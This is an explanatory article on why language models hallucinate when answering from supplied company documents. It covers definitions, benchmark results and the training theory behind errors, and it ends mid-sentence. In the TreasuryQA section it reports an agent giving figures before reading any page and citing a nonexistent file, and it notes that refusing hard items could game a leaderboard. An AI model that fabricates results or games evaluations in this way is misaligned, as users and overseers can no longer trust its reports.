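# Why Language Models Hallucinate Even When Given a Company's Documents

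## What counts as a hallucination when the model has been given the documents?

A hallucination is language model output that reads fluently but is false or has no basis in the material the model should have used. The word became widely known through chatbots that answered from their training data and invented court cases or citations. Many companies now give the model their own policies, contracts and records and ask it to answer from those. This makes invented answers rarer but does not eliminate them. The model sometimes states something that no document contains, takes a figure from the wrong record, or correctly answers a different question from the one asked. People commonly call all of these errors hallucinations. Researchers often use the word more narrowly but disagree on its definition.

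### Language models, tokens and context

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) uses the common approximation of 0.75 words per token, so a 4,000-word policy is a little over 5,000 tokens. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text. This process, called next-token prediction, then repeats on the longer text.

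The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Brunello puts the pretraining data of common small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as essentially a machine for completing text, and a user with a question needs more than that. Developers therefore train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on human preferences between rival answers. Any facts the model learns during training are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short.

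The context is everything the model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, any documents, and the user's question. The context can change with every question, while the model's memory stays fixed until someone trains it again. A company's internal rules are mostly not in that memory, because the company never published them. Brunello notes that a model asked about private information without any documents will give a wrong answer or, if its developers trained it well, a stock reply. The obvious fix is to put the documents into the context.

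### How a document gets into the context

Few companies can give a model their whole archive with every question, so most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection for relevant passages and places them in the context before the model answers. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two components, a retriever and a generator. It writes the answer as A = M(q, {r}), where q is the question, {r} is the set of retrieved passages and M is the language model.

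In practice, the system works in four steps. Before anyone asks a question, it splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. When a question arrives, it searches these passages by shared keywords, by similarity of meaning, or by both. (Search by meaning relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each passage and for the question, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers.) The system then assembles the context by taking the best-ranked passages, perhaps dropping near-duplicates, trimming the rest to fit, and adding the instructions and the question. Finally, the language model generates an answer. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, who work on AI at the accounting and consulting firm EY, describes much the same sequence but adds that passages can carry validity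 dates so that outdated rules drop out.

Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a figure from the sentence that restricts it to contractors. The search can also miss the relevant passage because the employee wrote "accommodation" and the policy uses "lodging". Both are retrieval errors, because the right information never reaches the context. A generation error occurs when the model receives the right passage but misuses it.

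Published classifications differ on which errors belong to retrieval and which to generation. Zhao and colleagues put outdated or irrelevant references on the retrieval side, and faulty reasoning or misinterpretation on the generation side. Brunello, following an earlier scheme, lists misunderstanding a retrieved passage among "retrieval-level causes", although the model received the passage and misread it. It seems better to classify errors by whether the needed passage reached the model, because anyone can check that by looking at the context. This criterion is slightly awkward when the context contains both the current policy and an outdated one, and the model takes its figure from the outdated one. The mistake then counts as a generation error, even though a stricter search would have prevented it.

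A retrieval error explains why the right answer is missing, but it does not explain why the model made up a figure. The model could have abstained, meaning it could have replied that the documents did not contain the answer.

### An invented example: the hotel limit

The following case is invented. An employee asks the company's assistant: "What is the 2026 hotel limit for employees in Germany?" The search puts four passages into the context:

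- the 2026 travel policy for employees, which sets the limit for Germany at 180 euros a night and explains how to book a room through the company's travel portal;
- the 2025 travel policy for employees, with a limit of 160 euros;
- the 2026 travel policy for contractors, with a limit of 140 euros;
- a notice about the opening hours of the canteen.

The right answer is 180 euros. The context is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to answer the question, but it also contains distractors, which are passages that do not help answer it. The canteen notice looks harmless, but the 2025 policy and the contractor policy look almost exactly like the passage that contains the answer.

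Three yes-or-no tests apply to any reply. Is everything in it true? Do the supplied documents support it, meaning that every claim follows from them? Does it answer the question? Below, we apply these tests to the right answer and five wrong ones. The last wrong answer responds to a different question, about the limit for Norway, which no document mentions.

| Reply | True? | Supported? | Answers the question? | What happened |
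|---|---|---|---|---|
| "180 euros." | yes | yes | yes | correct |
| "160 euros." | no | no | yes | figure from the wrong version |
| "150 euros." | no | no | yes | figure from memory |
| "180 euros, plus 15 euros for breakfast." | no | no | yes | invented addition |
| "Book your room through the travel portal." | yes | yes | no | answer to another question |
| "200 euros." (asked about Norway) | no | no | yes | invented limit, where abstention was right |

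A reply is a factual hallucination if it contains a claim that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. It is a relevance hallucination if it does not address the question, even if every claim in it is true and supported. The advice about the travel portal is a pure relevance hallucination, and the other four wrong replies are factual hallucinations. A reply can be both, such as a description of a booking procedure that does not exist.

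The 160-euro reply is a case of conflation, which means attaching a fact about one person, record or version to another. The number appears in the context, so a check that only searched the passages for "160" would accept the reply, but no passage supports the claim that 160 euros is the limit *for 2026*. The 150-euro figure, by contrast, appears nowhere in the context and must have come from the model's memory, perhaps because many published travel policies contain a similar figure. Researchers call such a disagreement between the supplied documents and the model's memory a knowledge conflict.

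The breakfast reply fails because it contains one bad claim, even though its main point is right. An employee who relies on that claim could be refused the 15 euros. For Norway, the correct reply would have been that the documents give no limit. That reply would be false for Germany, since the documents do give a limit there.

### Truth and support can come apart

In the table, the first two tests always give the same verdict. This is partly because the company's policy sets the hotel limit, so an answer that reads the current policy correctly is normally also true. But if the company raised the limit to 190 euros last week in a memo that nobody has added to the collection, "180 euros" follows from the documents but is false. If a separate payroll rule, also missing from the collection, grants 15 euros for breakfast, the breakfast reply is true by luck but still unsupported.

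In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when evaluators mix up the two tests. Their faithfulness test flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Their factual correctness test flags an answer only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or one that is false and specific enough to check, such as a date, name or number. The tests agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference does not mention, which only the faithfulness test flags.

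That disagreement mattered in practice when the team compared automatic graders, including seven language models acting as judges, with people who had labeled 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness. Graders that applied something like the faithfulness rule tended to flag answers that people had accepted. For most combinations of judge and answering model, rewording the judge's instructions to ask for factual correctness brought its labels closer to the human ones. The experiment used general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, and Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG. An employee who asks what the policy allows wants an answer that the policy supports, and a guess about breakfast that happens to be right is of little use to anyone who has to approve the claim.

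Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on which source is treated as the truth. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" in its context. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarization would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general-knowledge questions would call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose settling three things before calling anything a hallucination: which source counts as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

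In the hotel case, this proposal is more lenient toward invented additions than the support test is. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown, and count only false ones as hallucinations. The breakfast allowance is false if the company declares the 2026 policy to be the complete list of what it reimburses, but unknown if the policy omits meals because another document covers them. This leniency looks like a mistake for business use, since employees will trust an unknown claim as much as a true one. But the proposal is right to require a rule for which documents overrule which, and few companies have written one down.

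An answer can also be relevant to the question without being supported by the document. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) gives an example similar to the hotel limit, in which a customer asks how long short-term disability benefits last and the reference is a company's benefits document. One reply says 26 weeks within a year and another says 13 weeks. Both answer the question directly, but the document supports neither. The study focused on highly relevant but unfaithful replies because users find them hard to spot. Off-topic answers tend to be easier to notice.

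### What researchers call these failures

The oldest classification compares the output with the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. 160 and 150 euros are intrinsic because both conflict with the 2026 policy. The breakfast allowance and the Norwegian limit are extrinsic, and the advice about the travel portal fits neither category.

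Huang and colleagues wanted a scheme for general-purpose assistants and divided hallucinations differently, into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied, or from the rest of the output, and come in three kinds. Context inconsistency is a conflict with the supplied text, as when a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the summary places it in the mountains. Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the output, such as a correct step in solving an equation followed by a result that does not match it. Instruction inconsistency occurs when the model does something other than what the user asked. In their example, the user asks the model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and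 it replies that the capital of France is Paris. Huang and colleagues count this reply as a hallucination even though it is true. Of the established terms, instruction inconsistency is the closest to relevance hallucination.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations more finely, into eleven types, in order to train models that detect them. The breakfast allowance would be "baseless information", a label used only for tasks in which the output must stay within the given text. The 160-euro reply would be a "contradiction with input content". The travel-portal reply is harder to place, but it probably belongs with failures to meet a requirement of the task, which include addressing the wrong subject. It fits less well under the type for output that performs a different kind of task from the one requested, because it still answers a question, though the wrong one. *HAD* also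 makes omission a separate type. The three tests catch an omission only when it makes the reply misleading or leaves part of the question open.

Conflation has no category of its own. Xu and colleagues list confusion between time periods, individuals or events under factual errors, but they require factual errors to be consistent with the input. A mix-up between two supplied documents therefore counts as a contradiction, as do replies that ignored the documents altogether. Even with definitions this detailed, the types are hard to separate. When two annotators independently checked whether errors planted in the test data fitted their intended type, they agreed in about 81% of cases.

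Zhao and colleagues, who deal only with RAG, list six types, several of which fit the example. "Outdatedness" covers statements that were once correct but are now obsolete, such as the 160 euros. "Unverifiability" covers the Norwegian limit, and "instruction deviation" includes shifts of topic and incomplete answers.

None of these labels identifies a cause. A wrong figure is an intrinsic hallucination and a context inconsistency whether the model took it from the wrong document or from memory, and only the figure itself gives a clue to its source. Even "outdatedness" doesn't identify a cause, because an outdated figure can come from an old document in the context or from old training data.

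Business literature also sometimes reverses the terms. Shoeibi and colleagues use "intrinsic" for errors from the model's own reasoning or training, and "extrinsic" for misstatements about external facts and sources. Their example of the second kind is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine, when the supplied article reports that the regulator approved it. In the research literature, this is a clear case of intrinsic hallucination.

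### Does an irrelevant answer count?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition covers only the first of the three tests. The travel-portal reply passes that test, and so would an unsupported claim that happened to be true. Some research tools don't count irrelevant answers as hallucinations. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, requires the hallucinated answers in its data to be relevant to the question. The grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) count off-topic answers as refusals rather than hallucinations. Liu and colleagues classify a response that has its facts right but disregards the user's goal as an instruction-following error, not a hallucination.

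On the other side, Zhao and colleagues include responses "misaligned with user queries" in their definition of hallucination, and Huang and colleagues' translation example implies a similar view. Commercial usage also tends to count irrelevant answers as hallucinations. *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced a filter that checks whether responses are grounded in a reference source and relevant to the query, and described the two checks together as "hallucination detection". TDWI's *Model Hallucination*, a glossary entry for data professionals, lists "irrelevant" output beside incorrect and fabricated output. *LLM Hallucinations*, from the chatbot vendor Alhena AI, names irrelevant content as one of four types, with "source conflation" as another.

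"Relevance hallucination" is best treated as practitioners' shorthand, not an established research term. When a model leaves out or misreads part of a request, researchers call it instruction inconsistency, instruction deviation or, more recently, intent hallucination.

According to Liu and colleagues, the word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. It came to cover false statements later, as models began to answer general questions with no source to compare against. This history does not settle the question in favor of the narrow definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports an objection to the psychiatric metaphor itself, which is that a language model does not misperceive anything because it is indifferent to truth.

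Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged guess counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that the model states with confidence, so "I am not sure, but maybe 160 euros" would count as expressed uncertainty. The grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* would count the same guess as a hallucination even if it happened to be correct. Kim and colleagues examined text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

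A published hallucination rate therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it. If a system answers one in ten questions with true but useless advice about the travel portal, those answers add ten percentage points to its hallucination rate under Zhao and colleagues' definition but don't count as hallucinations under OpenAI's.

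## How often do models get supplied documents wrong?

Published error rates run from about 1% to more than 80%. They vary partly because the models differ, and partly because evaluators asked different questions, supplied different amounts of text and counted different things as errors. None of the measurements described here is based on a sample of the questions employees ask a real company assistant, so a company cannot assume that any of these rates applies to its own.

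### Questions that the documents cannot answer

The largest measurement comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026). Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from seven families including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. Each model answered questions about documents that filled a context of 32,000 tokens (32K), or roughly 24,000 words. Roig also tested the models that could handle more at 128K (roughly 96,000 words) and 200K (roughly 150,000 words). The study used 172 billion tokens, more than 99% of which were text that the models read.

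Evaluators usually start from real documents, have people write the correct answers, and let people or another language model grade the replies. Roig instead had a program fill a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn the records into readable documents, with no language model involved. Every fact in the documents therefore has an entry in the database, and a program can grade a reply by comparing it with that entry. Because the facts are invented, no model can have memorized them.

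The database also shows what the documents do not contain, so it can be used to write trap questions. Some are about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection, and others are about a detail that a particular document leaves out, like the question about the hotel limit for Norway. The right response to both kinds is to abstain. Roig calls the error rate on trap questions the fabrication rate.

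At 32K, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. The median model fabricated an answer to about one in four trap questions, and the worst, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, did so 78% of the time. At 128K the lowest rate was 3.19%. At 200K the lowest rate was 10.25%, for Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B.

Both the 1.19% and the 10% need some qualification. GLM 4.5 reached 1.19% at the settings that suited it best on this one measure, and at the settings that gave it the highest overall accuracy the rate was 1.88%. Only 11 models took part at 200K. Five of the seven that had stayed below 10% at 32K were missing, GLM 4.5 among them, because Roig left out models that did not natively support such long contexts. The two that remained behaved very differently. Qwen3 Next rose only from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6 went from 7% at 32K to 14% at 128K and 70% at 200K. (A later section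 takes up why length does this.)

A fabrication rate covers only the questions that the documents can't answer, so it also differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one employee question in twenty has no answer in the documents. A model that fabricates on a quarter of those would give an invented answer to a little over 1% of all questions. Errors on answerable questions add to that figure. GLM 4.5 gave wrong answers to about 2% of the questions that a single document could answer, and Llama 3.1 70B to about 10%. Roig separately reports results for questions that require combining several documents, because a wrong total can come from a missed document or bad arithmetic as easily as from an invention.

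Skill at finding facts was a poor predictor of fabrication. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but their fabrication rates were 3% and 50%. Model size was also a poor predictor. Llama 3.1 405B fabricated on 27% of trap questions, far more often than the much smaller GLM 4.5 Air. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication depends mainly on training. That seems plausible, although the study did not examine how the models were trained.

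Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and developers often choose this setting hoping for more factual answers. Across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of cases but the lowest fabrication rate in only 47%. The differences between temperatures were mostly small. Models fabricated about as often at zero as at higher temperatures, so random choice among tokens explains little of the fabrication.

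Small gaps between models mean little in these results. Qwen3 235B-A22B fabricated on 24.0% of trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated more than twice as often on AMD chips as on Nvidia chips at 32K. Roig tentatively attributes this gap to different versions of the software that ran the model. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and notes that nobody had replicated the findings with another method. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

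*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026), a smaller test, covers some of those. It asked 204 questions about a metric that did not exist in the target document, and placed material at the beginning, middle and end of each model's context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, which ran as an agent, scored 100%. With so few questions, a gap of one or two points comes down to a handful of answers, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is nearly 17 points. Closed models from the leading companies evidently differ a good deal in how often they invent a missing figure.

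### Finding one figure in an archive of scans

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on a harder task that looks more like office work. The models ran as agents, meaning they could call tools repeatedly before answering. The archive held 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury publications from 1793 to 2024, about 118,500 pages, with no machine-readable text. For each of 70 questions, an agent had to find the right volume in a replica of the file-storage service Dropbox, send pages to a text-recognition service called Reducto, and reply with one exact figure within 30 minutes. A program checked whether the figure fell within a narrow range around the correct value.

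Ten agents each attempted every question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 64.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon solved 60.0%. The difference between them was not statistically significant. The weakest agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, solved 16.7%.

Claude Opus 5.5's 35% failure rate includes errors other than hallucination. About three quarters of the 1,269 failed attempts gave a wrong number, and most of the others gave none. The most common cause, at 36% of failures, was a misread digit. The next most common were running out of time and reporting a printed figure that the table's own totals contradicted. A model classified the causes, and its classifications matched an independent check of a sample 93% of the time.

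One question asked for the combined balance of the states' unemployment trust fund accounts in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in "298" is faint in the scan and looks like a 6. Sixteen of 30 attempts gave the figure with a 6, and eleven were correct. An agent could have identified the digit by subtracting withdrawals from receipts on the same page.

The answer with a 6 is a factual hallucination, but the error may come from retrieval rather than from how the model writes text. If Reducto turned the 8 into a 6, the model received the wrong digit and repeated it faithfully. The two OpenAI agents never looked at a page image, so many of their misread digits probably arose this way. Across all the agents, misread digits caused errors in 7% of answers from clear scans and 56% from very blurry ones.

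An agent can quote a document accurately and still give the wrong answer. In seven questions, the Treasury's printed figure disagrees with the totals in its own table, and the answer key follows the totals. The agents answered correctly in 24% of attempts on these questions, compared with 41% on the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer.

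Of the two leading models, Gemini 4 Argon was right more often when it gave a number (83% of the time, against 69% for Claude Opus 5.5), but more than a quarter of its attempts reached the time limit without an answer. These figures imply that roughly 12% of Argon's attempts ended in a wrong number, compared with roughly 29% of Opus's. A company that fears wrong figures more than missing ones would reverse the ranking and put Argon ahead of Opus.

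Some failures were invented answers. In 36 attempts, Grok 4.7 gave a number before reading any page, often right after a file had failed to upload. In about half of its failures, the figures in its reply did not appear in anything it had read. One reply cited a file that does not exist, and another gave the answer as 1234.56.

Most of the wrong numbers were not random, since another agent gave the same wrong number in 62% of cases. In 72 of the 700 pairings of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number in all three attempts. Taking the most common answer across agents would have solved at most 50 of the 70 questions, although 68 had at least one correct attempt. Taking a majority vote among models is therefore a weak safeguard when they all read the same bad scan.

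The questions are harder than a typical sample because Tambi and colleagues built them around cells that a table's totals could confirm, which favors faint figures. They did not test how well people do on the same scans. The researchers work for Veris AI, which makes the Dropbox replica, and they released the benchmark with Reducto.

### Summaries of a single document

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarize a text. It relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32K tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. The model doesn't have to search for documents, and the passage nearly always contains the information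 it needs.

A separate model called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. If a model replies that it cannot summarize an article, Vectara leaves that refusal out of the rate. It separately reports how many articles each model did summarize, because a model could otherwise improve its position by refusing the difficult ones.

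At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger models that reason at length before answering did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. One possible reason is that these models draw more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid even when the conclusions are sound, but Vectara's results don't show whether this is the cause. Rates were higher for complex articles, such as a technical manual, than for simple news stories, and generally rose with article length.

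### Why the rates are so far apart

The four measurements differ in what they ask for, and they also treat the same cautious behavior in different ways.

| Measurement | Task | Declining to answer counts as | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig, trap questions at 32K | answer a question about something the documents do not contain | correct | 1.2% to 78% |
| Dilmegani | report a metric that the document does not contain | correct | 1.9% for GPT-5.5, 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
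| Tambi and colleagues | find one exact figure in scanned records | a failure | 35% to 83% |
| Vectara, late 2025 | summarize one article | neither | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |

A model's score on the first two tests doesn't predict its score on the Treasury questions, or vice versa. A model that declines whenever it is in doubt would do very well on the first two and badly on the Treasury questions, and its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard might even fall. A model that always gives its best guess would fail every trap question but lose nothing by guessing at a blurry digit.

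Longer answers also have more chances to fail. A reply to a trap question contains one claim that can be wrong, while a summary may contain dozens, and one bad claim can be enough for the whole summary to count as a failure. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a one-claim answer would fail 1% of the time, a ten-claim summary almost 10% and a thirty-claim summary about 26%. Vectara sets the maximum length of a summary according to the length of the article, so longer summaries may explain part of the rise in the error rate with article length.

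Roig could leave grading to a program, as could Tambi and colleagues, because each question had one right answer that was known in advance. A language model would have been a less reliable grader. When Tambi and colleagues gave one the answer keys, it marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them off by a single digit. A summary has no single right answer, so a person or a program has to judge whether each sentence follows from the source.

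People find this difficult too. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries by ten then-current models. The source passages were short, mostly under 500 tokens. The annotators labeled clear hallucinations "unwanted". They could also label an unsupported addition "benign" if common knowledge or reasoning made it acceptable to a reader, or "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it.

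The results depended heavily on which labels counted as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% when only unwanted hallucinations counted, 62% when questionable ones were added, and 84% when benign ones were also included. Its rank among the ten models fell from fourth to joint seventh. GPT-4o ranked first when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook it once benign ones were included. All of these rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult summaries. For a company assistant, benign additions should probably count, because even a correct addition may have no support in the company's documents.

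Bao and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly hallucinated, and 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a third category. Both values are for the labels after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

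Automatic detectors did little better than guessing on these summaries. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on faithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Twelve detectors scored between 45% and 58%. One version of Vectara's HHEM scored 56%, a result that carries some weight because several of the researchers work for Vectara. The scores are low partly because the team picked summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong about each summary. Bao and colleagues put the accuracy of such detectors below 80% on earlier, less selective benchmarks.

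Detector errors matter most at the top of a leaderboard, where the rates are lowest. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinates will still show a rate of 3%, and nobody can tell it apart from a model with a few real errors and fewer false alarms. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara, acknowledges such problems with HHEM and proposes a replacement called FaithJudge. This is a language model that is given human-labeled examples of hallucinations before it judges a new answer. The examples bring its verdicts closer to human ones, but they also pass on the annotators' decisions about borderline cases, including which unsupported additions to accept.

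## How much of it does next-token prediction explain?

Language models write by predicting the next token, and this is a common explanation for these errors. But all 35 models in Roig's test write this way, and their fabrication rates ranged from about 1% to 78%, so something else must explain why some models fabricate much more than others. Next-token prediction still contributes to fabrication, both when a model chooses a token and through training.

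### From scores to an answer

Suppose the assistant has received the four passages from the hotel example, and its reply so far reads: "The 2026 limit for employees in Germany is". The model processes the passages, the question and these words together, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last layer of the network has one output for each vocabulary entry, as *EMTeC*, a study of how people read machine-generated text, explains. Even "waffle" gets a score. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

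p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. After choosing each token, the model computes new scores for the longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the table treats each figure as a single token and ignores every other token.

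| Figure | Source | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2026 employee policy | 2.89 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 160 | 2025 employee policy | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 140 | 2026 contractor policy | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 150 | the model's memory | 0.00 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.12 |

At temperature 1, the program picks each figure as often as its probability indicates, so if 100 employees ask the same question, about 28 of them get a wrong limit even though the model ranks the right one first. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. The square of 0.72 is about 0.52 and the four squares add up to about 0.56, so the right figure's probability rises to 0.93. At temperature zero, all 100 employees get the right answer.

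Lowering the temperature works here only because 180 ranks first. If the model had given 0.72 to the outdated figure and 0.18 to the right one, a temperature of 0.5 would have raised the outdated figure to 0.93, and a temperature of zero would have produced it every time. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. That fits Roig's finding that models fabricated about as often at a temperature of zero as at higher temperatures. Random choice can explain an error that disappears when someone asks again, but not why a model ranks a wrong figure first.

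### What training rewards

The ranking depends on the weights, which are set during training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues describe the basic procedure in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). The model reads a passage and predicts the next token at every position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time.

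The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, write it as:

L = −(1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

S is the collection of training texts and |S| is the number of texts in it. In a text x, x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. p_θ(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that a model with weights θ gave to the token that actually came next. Each token adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.33 for a token with probability 0.72 and 3.2 for one with probability 0.04, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

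The formula for the loss has no term for truth or for support in a document, so a false sentence on a web page counts as much as a true one. But using the context lowers the loss. A contract that names a sum on page one will often repeat it on page nine, and a model that uses page one predicts page nine better. McCoy and colleagues note that a model can learn to summarize by predicting what follows the words "In summary". So next-token prediction also helps explain why models can answer from documents at all.

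Errors arise where the text is unpredictable, as in a sentence that gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty is always 5.9. If it puts 99% on one date and spreads the rest over the others, the penalty is 0.01 when that date is right and 10.5 when it is wrong, which happens 364 times in 365. Training therefore favors the even spread. A model that spreads its probability this way is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 30% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 30% are true. But when a program samples a date from the even spread, the date is almost always wrong.

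*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday to illustrate the conflict between predicting likely words and stating facts. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But if a model made up sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them would be false.

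### Why a pretrained model must make some errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this conflict into a theorem. They assume the training data contains no falsehoods and ask how often a model trained on it will still generate errors. To answer this, they compare generating a response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid.

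For each prompt c, the plausible responses fall into a valid set V_c and an erroneous set E_c. If the prompt asks for a birthday in a fixed format, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the 364 wrong dates. In the judging task, called "is it valid", half the examples are valid responses drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are erroneous responses picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c| and rejecting it otherwise. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364.

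The theorem says that for any pretrained model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous response, averaged over prompts.
- err_iiv is the share of "is it valid" examples that the rule gets wrong.
- max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of erroneous ones. For birthdays the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.
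- δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same responses.

If the rule misjudges 10% of birthday examples, a calibrated model must generate errors at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If δ were large, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by some constant and rescaling would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

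The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. In the birthday example, the first kind occurs when the rule accepts a wrong date, which means the model gave that date a probability above 1/364. In the judging task, the 364 wrong dates for a prompt share half of the examples, so each has a weight of only 1/728. The model's probability of generating the wrong date is therefore at least twice what that date adds to the misjudgment rate.

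Now suppose the rule rejects valid responses that make up 30% of the training distribution. These count for 15% of the judging task. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to responses below the threshold. Hardly any of this can fall on valid responses, because each prompt has at most two and each has a probability of 1/364 or less. Almost all of the 30% therefore falls on errors, which is again about twice the 15% that the rule misjudges.

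The best-known consequence concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. It builds on an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data are one-offs, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

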